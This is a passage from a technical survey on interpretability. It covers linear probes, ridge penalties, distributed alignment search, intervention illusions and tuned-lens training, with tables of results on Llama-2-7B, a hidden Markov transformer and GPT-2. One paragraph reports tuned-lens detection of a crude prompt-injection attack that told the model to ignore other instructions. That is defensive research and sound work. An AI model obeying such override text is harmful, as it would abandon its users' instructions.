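The researcher proposes a simple causal model of the task, with a variable such as "the first two objects are equal". For each base and source, the causal model gives the output expected if the variable took its value from the source. DAS then rotates the base and source activations with an orthogonal matrix, swaps the first k rotated coordinates, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to match the network's outputs to the causal model's as closely as possible,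 while the network's weights stay fixed. With k = 1, DAS learns a single direction, and the formula above describes the swap.

Geiger and colleagues score a result by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the output the causal model predicts. They trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the objects are equal within both pairs or unequal within both. DAS found subspaces for the two equality judgements with an accuracy of 1.00, while the best search over groups of individual neurons reached 0.60. A later version of DAS in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many dimensions to swap.

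### Least squares, ridge and DAS on two models

Emneby and colleagues compared all three methods on two models. For each model, they fitted ridge probes at about a dozen values of λ and kept the probe whose interventions worked best.

One model was a four-layer transformer, with 64 coordinates per activation, that Shai and colleagues had trained to predict the symbols emitted by a hidden Markov model. This one moves at random between three hidden states and emits one of three symbols at each step. An ideal predictor tracks the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far, which is called its belief. The belief determines the correct probabilities for the next symbol, so the researchers knew exactly what the network should output after any change of belief.

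They fitted probes for the belief on all 9,840 sequences of one to eight symbols, weighting each by its probability. To intervene, they made the smallest change to the activation that moved the probe's reading to a target belief. The intervention loss is the squared difference between the network's resulting output and the output the target belief implies, averaged over 496 targets and three starting points.

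The other model was Llama-2-7B, with the birth-year probe from earlier sections. The prompts stated that a named person "was born in 19", so the next digit gave the decade. Emneby and colleagues swapped the components along one direction between two people's activations, at the last token of the name in layer 8. The intervention loss is the squared difference between the model's expected decade after the swap and the source person's decade. Heinzerling and Inui had already found directions that change this model's answers about numeric attributes such as birth years, so a probe whose direction fails to change the answer has missed one that can.

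| Model | Direction | Decoding loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Hidden Markov | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Hidden Markov | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
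| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | – |

DAS does not fit labels, so its decoding loss comes from a linear readout fitted afterwards within its subspace. For the hidden Markov model, each method gives a plane, and the angle is the larger of the two principal angles between a pair of planes.

On both models, least squares had the lowest decoding loss and by far the highest intervention loss. On Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. The ridge and DAS directions roughly halved that loss, but they still gave only partial control. A squared error of 6.4 means a typical miss of about 2.5 decades, compared with 3.7 without intervention.

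The 26.3° angle between the ridge and DAS directions corresponds to a cosine of 0.90. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so the agreement is very strong for two methods fitted to different targets. The ridge fit used a λ of 10,000 on the summed loss, or 1.25 in the notation used here.

A strong ridge penalty favours covariance with the label, not variance, so a high-variance direction unrelated to the label gets no weight apart from sampling noise. The top principal component of the Llama activations had a variance of 25,570, about 6,700 times the variance along the ridge probe's direction, yet the probe gave it little weight.

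Emneby and colleagues also tested whether directions that have no effect individually might have one in combination. They ran DAS within the span of the principal components with the most least-squares weight and found no effective direction for either model. The seven components they used for the hidden Markov model held over 99.9% of the probe's squared weight. The 100 components they used for Llama-2-7B held only 34.8%, so most of that probe's squared weight was not tested.

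### Where overfitting explains the failure and where it does not

Sampling noise was enough to explain the birth-year probe's held-out loss of 0.38, and it probably also explains most of the probe's failure under intervention. The ridge probe had a held-out loss of 0.28, so the researcher could have spotted the problem with an ordinary held-out test.

A check by Emneby and colleagues supports this reading. They found the principal directions from one half of the prompts and measured each direction's covariance with birth year on the other half. Of the 4,096 covariances, 120 were more than three standard errors from zero, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Only a small minority of directions therefore clearly carry information about birth year, and least squares spread most of its weight over the others.

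Sampling noise cannot explain the result for the hidden Markov model, because the probe was trained on every sequence up to eight symbols long. Emneby and colleagues also held some sequences out of training. On those, the least-squares probe had a loss of 0.00043 and the ridge probe 0.0049, about eleven times higher. Choosing by held-out loss would therefore have selected the least-squares direction, which the model does not use. Held-out loss can reveal that a pattern fails to recur in new data, but a network can carry a pattern in every input without using it.

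The paper does not explain why these low-variance directions covary with the belief. Rounding may be part of the answer. A single direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, held 91.5% of the least-squares probe's squared weight. Its standard deviation, about 10⁻⁹, is smaller than the rounding error of a 32-bit number close to 1. If the network ran at that precision, much of the probe's direction may reflect rounding error. The probe would be just as useless for steering, but the experiment would be weaker evidence that networks carry faint, unused copies of what they compute.

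### Weights and patterns

A probe can also put large weights on coordinates that contain no information about the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained this problem to brain researchers, who were using decoder weights to map where mental processes take place.

Suppose one sensor records a signal plus interference, x₁ = s + d, and a second records only the interference, x₂ = d. The best decoder is x₁ − x₂, with weights (1, −1). The second sensor contains no signal, but it gets as much weight as the first because subtracting it cancels the interference. In another example, the sensor with no signal gets twice the weight of the sensor with the signal.

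Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights, which extract a signal from the data, from the pattern, which describes how the data change when the signal changes. For a single probe with weights w on activations with covariance Σ, the pattern is proportional to

a = Σw

The vector Σw gives the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's score. In the sensor example, if s and d are independent and s has variance 1, then Σw = (1, 0), so the entry for the sensor without signal is zero.

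Least-squares weights are Σ⁻¹c, where Σ is the covariance of the activations and c is their covariance with the label, so the correction, which multiplies the weights by Σ, gives back c. A ridge probe's direction also approaches c as the penalty grows without limit.

In the two-coordinate example, multiplying the useless direction (0, 100) by Σ gives the pattern (1, 0.01), which is less than one degree from the direction the model uses. Weights are the natural choice for detection, but patterns are generally more natural for steering, because adding a pattern changes the activation the way a change in the label usually does.

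The pattern also has sampling noise. Along a direction unrelated to the label, this noise grows with the activations' standard deviation, whereas the noise in a least-squares weight shrinks. With 8,000 prompts and a label of variance 1, the standard error of the covariance along Llama's top principal component is about 1.8. The covariance of birth year with the chosen ridge direction cannot exceed the square root of that direction's variance, or about 2.0. A single unrelated direction could therefore add almost as much noise to the pattern as there is signal. This may be why the intervention loss on Llama-2-7B rose again at very large λ. A moderate penalty limits the noise from both the lowest-variance and the highest-variance directions.

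Haufe and colleagues say that regularization does not make weights interpretable. In their simulations, with 64 channels, 1,000 samples and a strong distractor in each dataset, the weights of an unpenalized logistic classifier correlated at 0.44 with the true pattern. A ridge penalty tuned by cross-validation raised this to 0.76, and applying the correction raised it to at least 0.96. Cross-validation selects the penalty that gives the most accurate predictions, and accurate prediction requires the classifier to keep cancelling the distractor. The finding is compatible with the Llama result, where the researchers chose the penalty for its effect on the output.

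### The argument from decoding to use

Papers that interpret a probe's direction often rely, openly or not, on an argument like this:

1. A linear function of the activations predicts the label on new inputs.
2. So the activations contain information about the label.
3. So the model represents the label along the probe's weight vector.
4. So the model uses that direction to produce its output.

A probe's accuracy on a test set is good evidence that the activations contain information about the label if the test set is truly separate from the training set and the probe can't rely on a shortcut, such as a feature that merely correlates with the label. Control tasks and grouped splits, covered earlier, help to check both conditions.

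A probe can show that an activation contains information about a label, but researchers cannot infer from this which way the activation moves when the label changes. The probe's prediction depends on its whole weight vector, and parts of that vector may serve only to cancel interference. With limited data, much of the vector may be noise.

A direction can carry the label without the model using it. The coordinate x₂ tracks z perfectly, but the output does not depend on it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found something similar in image models trained to count objects. The count could be decoded accurately from the object tokens in the final layer, but replacing those tokens' activations had no effect on the output.

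A direction can also be important even if a probe decodes poorly from it. Huang and Chang found that object tokens in the middle layers had strong effects even though probes decoded the count from them only weakly. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) tested how well directions in Qwen3-VL-8B distinguished two kinds of task. A probe on all coordinates identified the task with an accuracy of 1.000, and random single directions averaged 0.825. The direction with the strongest causal effect scored 0.540, close to chance.

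*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (2015) gives the general reasons with small causal diagrams. If a hidden process drives both a brain signal and a response, the signal helps predict the response without causing it. If one signal drives a second, and only the second drives the response directly, a decoder that has the second gains nothing from the first and may give it no weight, even though it is a real cause.

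### When a swap overstates the model's use of a direction

An intervention directly tests whether the model uses a direction, but a successful one still needs interpreting. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how swapping activations along a direction can create an effect that the model does not normally have.

Take two perpendicular unit directions, p and q. The activation differs by δ along p between the base and the source, but nothing downstream responds to p. The output does respond to q, but the activation is the same along q for both inputs. Swapping the whole activation therefore has no effect. Now swap only along v = (p + q)/√2. The two activations differ by δ/√2 along v, so the swap adds

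(δ/√2) v = (δ/2) p + (δ/2) q

The output changes because the swap moves the activation along q, which neither input does on its own. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find such a direction in a part of a language model that, according to earlier work, contributed almost nothing to the task. They consider the residual stream less prone to the illusion. Other researchers dispute their interpretation.

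Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, proved that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping all of it. In the example, swapping along (p − q)/√2 adds (δ/2)p − (δ/2)q, which cancels the change along q. One part has a larger effect than the whole exactly when the remaining parts change the output in the opposite direction.

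Suppose the output depends linearly on the activation, and let θ be the angle between the direction in which the activation changes and the direction to which the output responds. The single direction with the largest effect lies halfway between these two. Swapping the activation along it has (1 + cos θ)/(2 cos θ) times the effect of swapping the whole activation, which is 3.4 times at 80 degrees.

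DAS will find such directions if its training objective keeps rewarding larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on film-review sentiment in Qwen2.5-0.5B, training DAS with the usual cross-entropy loss on the last activation before the output. The learned direction had 3.0 times the effect of swapping the entire activation. They removed most of the excess across their experiments by changing the objective to match the network's own effect. They recommend reporting the effect of the whole swap alongside any learned direction.

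Emneby and colleagues trained DAS on Llama-2-7B to minimize the squared distance from the source's true decade, which penalizes overshooting. But even swapping the whole activation at one token in layer 8 might not move the model all the way to that decade. Without that swap for comparison, we can't tell whether the remaining loss of 6.4 comes from a poor direction or from the limits of changing one token in one layer.

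DAS is also an estimator fitted in many dimensions, so it can exploit random patterns, as probes can. Geiger and colleagues ran it on untrained networks that performed the task at chance. DAS could not control small networks, but its interchange accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. Even a perfect score can mislead about what a subspace represents. In a BERT model, DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails another, but closer analysis showed that it held the identities of the two words.

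### Is it circular to choose λ by intervention?

Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the ridge penalty by its intervention loss, which raises the worry that the probe passes the causal test only because they selected it to pass. They answer that they chose from about a dozen directions, each fitted to labels alone, so the selection could not have produced a good direction if none of them was good.

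This answer is convincing for the agreement with DAS. The best of a dozen random directions in 4,096 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.03 with any given target, while the selected ridge direction had a cosine of 0.90. Choosing among so few candidates cannot produce a match that close, so most of it must come from fitting the probe to the labels.

The reported loss of 7.1 is less independent, because the paper used intervention loss both to select the probe and to evaluate it. The resulting bias is probably small for the probe, which was chosen from a dozen candidates, but could be larger for DAS, which fitted 4,096 coordinates to the intervention results. The paper reports held-out results only for decoding, so overfitting by DAS may explain part of the small gap between 7.1 and 6.4. Choosing λ on one set of people and testing the interventions on another would settle this. Repeating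 the whole sweep with shuffled birth years would also show how much selection alone can lower the intervention loss.

When a researcher uses an intervention to select λ, the probe supplies only a short list of candidate directions. The evidence that the model responds to one of them comes from the intervention, so presenting that intervention as independent confirmation of the decoding result counts the same evidence twice.

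### The case for leaving out the penalty

*Molecules Meet Language* (May 2026) deliberately used unregularized regression for steering. Its model compresses a molecule, written as a string of symbols, into 256 numbers and decodes them back into a molecule. The researchers fitted linear probes to predict chemical properties from these numbers, shifted the numbers along a probe's weights, and measured the properties of the decoded molecules.

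They argue that a ridge penalty may shrink or rotate the weight vector, so they treat ridge as a tool for prediction and use it only as a sensitivity check. Shrinkage is harmless here because they rescale each direction to length 1 before using it. The concern is rotation, which in the two-coordinate example improves the direction if the model uses x₁ and ruins it if the model uses x₂.

Sampling noise gave little reason to add a penalty. With 635,522 training molecules and 256 dimensions, there were about 2,500 examples per dimension, so estimation error in least squares should add only about 0.04% of the noise variance to the prediction error. Steering 50 starting molecules along the fitted direction steadily raised the median value for six properties, including fat solubility and polar surface area, so an unregularized probe can find directions that change a model's output.

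But this test was easier to pass than one that swaps a component between two real molecules, which would keep the steps to a natural size. The researchers moved up to 150 units from each starting point, while a typical draw from the model's Gaussian prior has a length of about 16. The encoded molecules may be more spread out than the prior, but steps this long could let a direction work even if only a small part of it affects the decoder.

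The sensitivity check also provides little evidence about steering, because it compares only predictions and the researchers did not decode any molecules along the ridge directions. Ridge raised the average R² from 0.707 to 0.741. If both probes had the full training set, the penalty cannot explain that gain and something else must have differed between the two fits, because no linear probe could beat least squares by more than its tiny sampling error.

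Leaving out the penalty is reasonable when examples far outnumber dimensions and no direction is nearly constant. In that case, a light penalty would give almost the same direction. Leaving it out is also right when the model stores a signal at low amplitude and amplifies it later, as in the example where the output is 100x₂. A penalty is the safer default when there are few examples per dimension or many directions of very low variance. The hidden Markov experiment shows that a large sample alone does not make least squares safe.

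Low variance along the fitted direction is an easily computed warning sign that the model may not use that direction. On the hidden Markov model, the variance was about 400 million times smaller for least squares than for ridge. But it cannot be used to choose the penalty λ, because it keeps rising as λ grows, even after the interventions have started to get worse. All of this evidence concerns probes for continuous quantities, and only one of the two models was a large language model. Emneby and colleagues leave open whether choosing the penalty by intervention also works for logistic probes, which are more common.

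## Fitting a tuned lens: starting point, weight decay and rank limits

At d = 4,096, a tuned lens has about 16.8 million parameters per layer. Researchers can train it on tens of millions of unlabeled tokens, which keeps its sampling noise fairly low. Its training target causes more serious problems than overfitting does.

### The training objective

Belrose and colleagues fitted the lens by minimizing the average, over token positions, of the divergence between the model's final distribution p and the lens's distribution q:

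KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) log(p(v)/q(v))

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Training on p is less noisy than training on the actual next token, which is a single draw from many plausible continuations. Belrose and colleagues add that training on p doesn't reward the lens for learning anything about the text that the model hasn't learned. The lens can still learn to predict things that the model computes only in later layers.

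### Identity plus a learned change

If the remaining layers add some vector to the activation on average, using that vector as the offset c gives better predictions than the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues added the matrix A because the covariance of the activations also changes between layers, and a few coordinates have very high variance in some layers but not in others.

The matrix can be written as

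A = I + Δ

where I is the identity matrix and Δ is the learned change. Training starts with Δ and c at zero, so at that point the tuned lens is exactly the logit lens. Weight decay, which Belrose and colleagues set to λ = 0.001, acts like an extra term in the loss:

(λ/2)(‖Δ‖² + ‖c‖²)

Here ‖Δ‖² is the sum of the squared entries of Δ. As with a ridge penalty, a larger λ pulls the learned parameters towards zero, where the tuned lens is the same as the logit lens.

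If the decay applied to A itself, a strong penalty would instead shrink A to zero, and the lens would give the same readout for every activation. The paper's formula is ambiguous about where the decay applies, but the developer levmckinney explained in a code comment in *Reorginize lenses* that the software adds the learned change to h so that weight decay pulls the lens towards the identity.

The identity is a sensible target because each layer adds its output to the residual stream. If the remaining layers add little, the final state is close to h.

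### The training run

Belrose and colleagues trained their lenses for 250 steps of stochastic gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which carries part of each step's movement into the next. The learning rate started at 1.0 for most models and fell linearly. Each step used 262,144 tokens, or 65.5 million in total. Where possible, the training text came from the validation set of the model's pretraining data. They evaluated the lenses on 16.4 million tokens from a separate part of that set.

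Stopping after 250 steps also regularizes the lens, even without weight decay, because gradient descent starts from Δ = 0 and moves slowly along directions in which the loss is nearly flat. Suppose the loss is quadratic with curvature 0.001 along some direction. Weight decay of 0.001 would hold the lens halfway between the identity and the unpenalized optimum. With no decay, 250 steps would take the lens 12% of the way to that optimum without momentum, or about 71% with a momentum of 0.9, a common setting. Early stopping therefore matters about as much as the decay.

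A rough calculation suggests that little sampling noise remains. The training text came in chunks of 2,048 tokens. If errors within a chunk have a correlation of 0.1, the formula from the section on sample size makes 65.5 million tokens equivalent to about 319,000 independent ones. At d = 4,096, a least-squares map would then have an excess error of 1.3% of the noise variance. The tuned lens minimizes KL divergence instead of squared error, so this figure is only a rough guide to its sampling noise.

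Longer training runs also show no sign of overfitting. Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, trained lenses with no weight decay on GPT-2 Small and on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. KL on held-out text fell throughout training in every run that used the full objective. On GPT-2 Small, it was 12% to 35% higher at step 250 than at step 1,000, partly because the learning rate was still high then. If training stops early, a lens's distance from its optimum may therefore be due more to unfinished training than to a shortage of text.

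The scores in the 2023 paper are now mainly of historical interest. Its largest model had 20 billion parameters. One of its main results was near-perfect detection of prompt injection on five of nine tasks, but it tested only one crude attack, which told the model to ignore other instructions. Pettyjohn and colleagues repeated this test on newer models of up to 70 billion parameters and got a mean AUROC of 0.997 on the same five tasks.

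### Limiting the rank of the change

A rank constraint limits how many independent directions the learned change can use. The lens writes Δ as a product of two thin matrices:

Δ = LR

R is an r × d matrix and L is a d × r matrix. R computes r weighted sums of the activation's coordinates, and L turns those r numbers into a change to the activation. The rest of the activation is unchanged, as in the logit lens.

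The two matrices have 2dr entries in total. At d = 4,096 and r = 32, that is 262,144 parameters, compared with about 16.8 million for an unrestricted Δ. The constraint has to apply to Δ, not A, because a rank-32 A would reduce the activation to 32 numbers.

L and R cannot both start at zero, because the gradient of each is proportional to the other and neither would ever change. Pettyjohn and colleagues start R at random values and L at zero, so the lens still begins as the logit lens.

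### When a rank limit reduces error

The theory is clearest for squared error, where the method is called reduced-rank regression. Statisticians have studied it since the 1950s. Ordinary least squares with many outputs fits each output separately, so it gains nothing from outputs that depend on the same few features of the input. Reduced-rank regression makes them share:

1. Fit every output by least squares.
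2. Find the principal directions of the fitted outputs.
3. Keep only the part of each prediction that lies along the top k directions.

Bunea, She and Wegkamp (2010), in *Optimal selection of reduced rank estimators of high-dimensional matrices*, proved that the expected total squared error over the training inputs is, up to constant factors, at most

(squared size of the discarded components) + σ²k(n + q)

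where σ² is the noise variance, n is the number of outputs and q is the number of independent inputs. The first term is the squared bias from the rank limit and the second is variance. Without a rank limit, the variance is σ²nq. For a lens, n and q both equal d, so the limit replaces a term proportional to d² with one proportional to kd.

The rank limit helps when the components it discards are smaller than the noise it removes. Bunea and colleagues choose the rank by keeping only components that are larger than noise alone would produce. The table gives the error per example, summed over all 4,096 outputs, in units of σ². The rank-32 column is based on a count of free parameters and assumes that the 32 components stand out clearly from the noise.

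| Independent examples | Noise, no rank limit | Noise, rank 32 | Smallest component that stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,678 | 26 | 1.6 |
| 100,000 | 168 | 2.6 | 0.16 |
| 319,000 | 53 | 0.8 | 0.05 |
| 65,500,000 | 0.26 | 0.004 | 0.0003 |

With 10,000 examples, a rank limit of 32 helps unless the discarded components have a combined variance of more than about 1,650σ². With 319,000 examples, that threshold falls to about 52σ². More components stand out from the noise as the sample grows, so the best rank rises, and a limit that helps a lens trained on a small corpus can hurt one trained on a large corpus.

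*Generalized High-Dimensional Trace Regression via Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2017) extends the method to other kinds of output, using a penalty on the sum of the matrix's singular values. The error again depends on the rank times d instead of d², so the same reasoning probably applies to lenses trained on KL divergence.

Reduced-rank regression ranks components by how much they change the predictions, which can differ from how large they are in the matrix. Suppose two activation coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.0001, and Δ multiplies them by 0.5 and 2. Truncating the matrix to rank 1 keeps its largest entry, the 2, which contributes only 0.0004 to the output variance. Reduced-rank regression keeps the 0.5, which contributes 0.25.

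### LoRA-Lens

Trimigno, Lombardo and Cagnoni presented a rank-limited lens called LoRA-Lens in *Low-Rank Lens for Scalable LLMs Interpretability* (ESANN, April 2026). They set the rank to the model's width, d, divided by 4, 16, 32 or 64. At d = 4,096, this gives ranks of 1,024, 256, 128 and 64, with about 8.4, 2.1, 1.0 and 0.5 million parameters per layer. They recommend dividing by 32, which reduces the lenses for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from 537 million parameters to 34 million.

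The fidelity measure was the average gap, over layers, between the KL of LoRA-Lens and that of an ordinary tuned lens. At the recommended rank, the gap was 0.12 for OLMo models, 0.15 for Qwen and 0.14 for Gemma. The published formula for LoRA-Lens has no offset c. If the trained lenses also lacked one, that could explain some of the gap.

Trimigno and colleagues justify the rank limit by claiming that the matrices in ordinary tuned lenses are intrinsically low-rank, but their evidence is weak. They report that most of a matrix's energy (the sum of its squared singular values) is in the top half of its components. They also report that its participation ratio, which measures how many components share the energy, is near half the model's width. But a square matrix of independent Gaussian random numbers also has about 89% of its energy in the top half and a participation ratio of half its width.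 Their third figure is an effective rank below 3% of the width, but under the standard definitions the effective rank is at least as large as the participation ratio.

Pettyjohn and colleagues found the opposite on GPT-2 Small. The best rank-64 approximation to the full learned change kept only 59% of its energy, and the change stayed close to full rank throughout training.

### OmniLens

Pettyjohn and colleagues call their own rank-limited lens OmniLens. It includes an offset and works on the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks as well as on the residual stream. They trained it on GPT-2 Small, where d is 768, at nine ranks. The table shows some of the results on 131,072 held-out tokens. The last column is the share of positions where the top token matches that of the full-rank lens, averaged over layers.

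| Rank | Parameters in Δ | KL, final layer | KL, mean over layers | Same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,536 | 0.076 | 1.037 | 47% |
| 8 | 12,288 | 0.055 | 0.799 | 57% |
| 32 | 49,152 | 0.048 | 0.696 | 66% |
| 64 | 98,304 | 0.043 | 0.600 | 70% |
| 128 | 196,608 | 0.040 | 0.574 | 75% |
| 384 | 589,824 | 0.036 | 0.539 | 79% |
| No limit | 589,824 | 0.041 | 0.543 | 100% |

A lens trained at rank 64 came within 7% of the full-rank lens at the final layer, but truncating the trained full-rank lens to rank 64 raised its KL by 54%. This can happen because truncation keeps the largest parts of the matrix, while training at a fixed rank keeps the parts that matter most for the predictions, as in the two-coordinate example above.

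These results strongly suggest that rank limits save money. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, 482 OmniLenses have 509 million parameters in total, while a full-rank lens on the residual stream at each layer would need 5.4 billion. Pettyjohn and colleagues could not train full-rank lenses on that model with their setup.

These results provide little evidence that rank limits reduce estimation error. Held-out KL fell at every step up to rank 384, whereas if sampling noise were a serious problem, it would have fallen and then risen again as the rank increased. The full-rank lens can represent every rank-384 map, so the slightly lower KL at rank 384 must come from differences in training. The gap is also smaller than the spread between three full-rank runs with different random seeds (0.039 to 0.049 at the final layer). At the lowest ranks, which save the most parameters, the limit increases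 bias more than it reduces variance.

Measuring estimation error would require training lenses on separate samples of text, at several sample sizes and ranks, and comparing the results. Neither paper did this. The comparison should probably include the readouts as well as the KL, because the rank-384 and full-rank lenses have almost the same mean KL but their top tokens differ at about a fifth of positions (last column of the table). Some of these differences may be near ties, and comparing two full-rank runs would show how much disagreement to expect from training alone.

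OmniLens also has an option that saves memory but changes what the lens estimates. Comparing p and q only on the model's 256 most likely tokens reduced peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB, but it raised the mean KL from 0.600 to 1.053 because the objective then does not penalize probability that the lens puts on other tokens. Fitting on more text would not remove this error. Adding a random, correctly weighted sample of 256 other tokens makes the objective unbiased again, and this version had a mean KL of 0.637 and used 8.2 GB.

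### A lens that ignores its input

Gurnee and colleagues compared the tuned lens with the logit lens and the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. In the early layers, up to layer 33, the tuned lens had a much lower KL than the logit lens, but their linear parts were nearly the same, with an average cosine of about 0.9 between the vectors they assign to each token. After the researchers removed the learned offset, the KL between the two lenses' readouts fell almost to zero.

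The tuned lens's advantage in these layers therefore comes almost entirely from c, which is the same for every input. A constant can lower the KL a great deal. For any fixed readout q,

average KL(p‖q) = average KL(p‖p̄) + KL(p̄‖q)

where p̄ is the average of the model's final distributions. The best fixed readout is p̄ itself, which simply reports how often the model predicts each token.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of two tokens and predicts (0.9, 0.1) in one context and (0.5, 0.5) in another, equally common context. A fixed readout of (0.5, 0.5) has an average KL of 0.27 bits. Changing it to (0.7, 0.3), the average of the two distributions, reduces this to 0.15 bits, although the readout still contains no information about the context.

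The logit lens has a lot of room for this kind of improvement. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, its average KL divergence must be at least the 4 to 5 bits given in the first section. An offset that corrects the overall token frequencies can remove much of this divergence.

A tuned lens that can extract no information about the context does best by predicting common tokens, whether or not the model is making a guess. This complicates a conclusion in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, in which Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to four open models. They conclude that early layers make guesses based on word frequency, which later layers refine. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the lens's top tokens were among the ten most common in English Wikipedia, compared with about a third of the model's final predictions. They point out that guessing a common token is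 the best strategy without any information about the context, but the lens would produce this pattern even if the model made no guess.

Gupta and colleagues report that their ablations of the tuned lens confirm that the results reflect information in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues studied different models, so the offset may matter less in the four open models. One could check this directly by removing the offset, or by giving the lens activations from unrelated text, and seeing whether the common tokens still rank highest.

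### Skipping ahead to the output

In later layers the tuned lens does respond to its input, but its readout often shows the model's eventual answer instead of the concepts the model is using. Gurnee and colleagues used one prompt that required the model to identify Mars to answer "red". The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens's top token was "red" from layer 38 onwards.

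An affine map can produce an answer that the layer has not yet computed. Suppose an activation contains a feature for Mars and a feature for a question about color, but nothing for red. In the training text, the Mars feature tends to precede "red", "planet" and "rover", so the lens learns to add 3 to the score of each. It also learns to add 3 to "red", "blue" and "green" for the color feature. When both features are present, the lens adds their contributions, so "red" scores 6, the other four tokens score 3, and softmax gives "red" a probability of 83%.

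The *Tuned Lens* software documentation describes the map as a replacement for the model's remaining layers. A good replacement should reproduce the result of those layers, including any reasoning steps they carry out.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested the lenses on six sets of prompts with a known intermediate concept. The tuned lens recovered fewer of these concepts than the logit lens or the Jacobian lens. It found almost none in two of the sets, where the next token was a period or a line break. But the tuned lens agreed best with the model's final output at every layer, and the Jacobian lens agreed with it less than the logit lens did through most of the network.

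More text would not fix either problem, because a larger sample brings the fitted lens closer to the affine map with the lowest expected KL. That map is close to constant when an early layer has little linear information about the output, and it combines the ingredients of an answer when a layer contains them. Stronger weight decay would weaken the shortcut by pulling the lens back towards the logit lens, but the logit lens is often unreadable in early layers. A rank limit keeps the components that most improve the prediction, which may well include the shortcuts.

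### What a low held-out KL leaves open

Held-out KL measures how well an affine function of a layer's activations predicts the model's output. A low value does not show that the layer contains the prediction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws that conclusion when it says that the tuned lens reveals factual information emerging much earlier than the logit lens would suggest. The information needed to predict a fact may be present early, but the lens may be what combines it into a prediction. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that the tuned lens, which is designed to show what a model is likely to predict, may obscure the steps in between.

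A lens with only an offset, where Δ is fixed at zero, is a useful baseline. If it has nearly the same KL as the full tuned lens, the learned matrix adds almost nothing. A larger difference shows that a linear map can extract more information from the layer about the model's output, although the model may not have used that information yet.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the lens relies on the same features as the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, they found the directions that most affected the lens and replaced the activation's component along each with its average. The sizes of the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the lens does not depend on directions irrelevant to the model, but the lens could still be skipping ahead. Removing the Mars feature would make "red" less likely in both the lens's output and the model's,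 even if the layer contained no representation of red.

Gupta and colleagues have stronger evidence for one of their claims because it does not depend on a lens. They copied activations from a sentiment task into a run of the same model on a multiple-choice question. When they copied activations in early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D. When they copied them in later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". The change happened at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options at the top, so in this case the lens's readout tracked a change in the model's behavior.

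## What a Jacobian lens estimates, and when a regression would agree

As the first section explained, a regression from activations to final-layer states and a Jacobian lens estimate different quantities. Suppose the remaining layers turn an activation h into a final-layer state y = f(h). The regression estimates the best-fit slope

B = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

and the Jacobian lens estimates the average derivative

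J = E[∂f/∂h]

Both are d × d matrices. E denotes the average over the model's activations on the corpus. B depends on how activations and final states vary together, while J depends on how f responds to a very small change at each activation.

### Why the two agree for Gaussian activations

Yan and colleagues connect the two slopes using integration by parts. Take a single coordinate, let p be its probability density, and assume that f(h)p(h) goes to zero far from the center. Then

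E[f′(h)] = ∫ f′(h)p(h) dh = −∫ f(h)p′(h) dh = −E[f(h)s(h)]

where s(h) = p′(h)/p(h) is the slope of the log density, known as the score. For a Gaussian with mean μ and variance σ², the score is −(h − μ)/σ². Substituting this gives

E[f′(h)] = E[f(h)(h − μ)]/σ² = Cov(f(h), h)/Var(h)

which is the best-fit slope. The same steps with d coordinates give J = B. This result is known as Stein's lemma, and it holds however nonlinear f is, as long as f is differentiable and doesn't grow too fast.

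For any other smooth density, write the score as its Gaussian part plus a remainder:

s(h) = −Σ⁻¹(h − μ) + r(h)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations, and r is zero everywhere only if they are Gaussian. The exact gap is then

B − J = E[(f(h) − E[f(h)]) r(h)ᵀ]

Yan and colleagues point out that the size of the gap between the two slopes is at most the root-mean-square variation of the output times the root-mean-square size of the remainder r. Because r is also uncorrelated with h, any linear part of f contributes nothing to the gap. The two slopes therefore differ only if the activations are non-Gaussian and the remaining layers are nonlinear.

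### The slopes of a cubic

Let f(h) = h³, and let h have mean 0 and variance 1. The derivative is 3h², which averages 3 whatever the shape of the distribution. The best-fit slope is Cov(h³, h) = E[h⁴], which depends heavily on the shape.

| Distribution of h | Average derivative | Best-fit slope |
|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally likely | 3 | 1 |
| Uniform from −√3 to √3 | 3 | 1.8 |
| Gaussian | 3 | 3 |
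| Laplace (heavier tails) | 3 | 6 |

Heavy tails raise the best-fit slope because squared error gives most weight to extreme values, where h³ is steepest.

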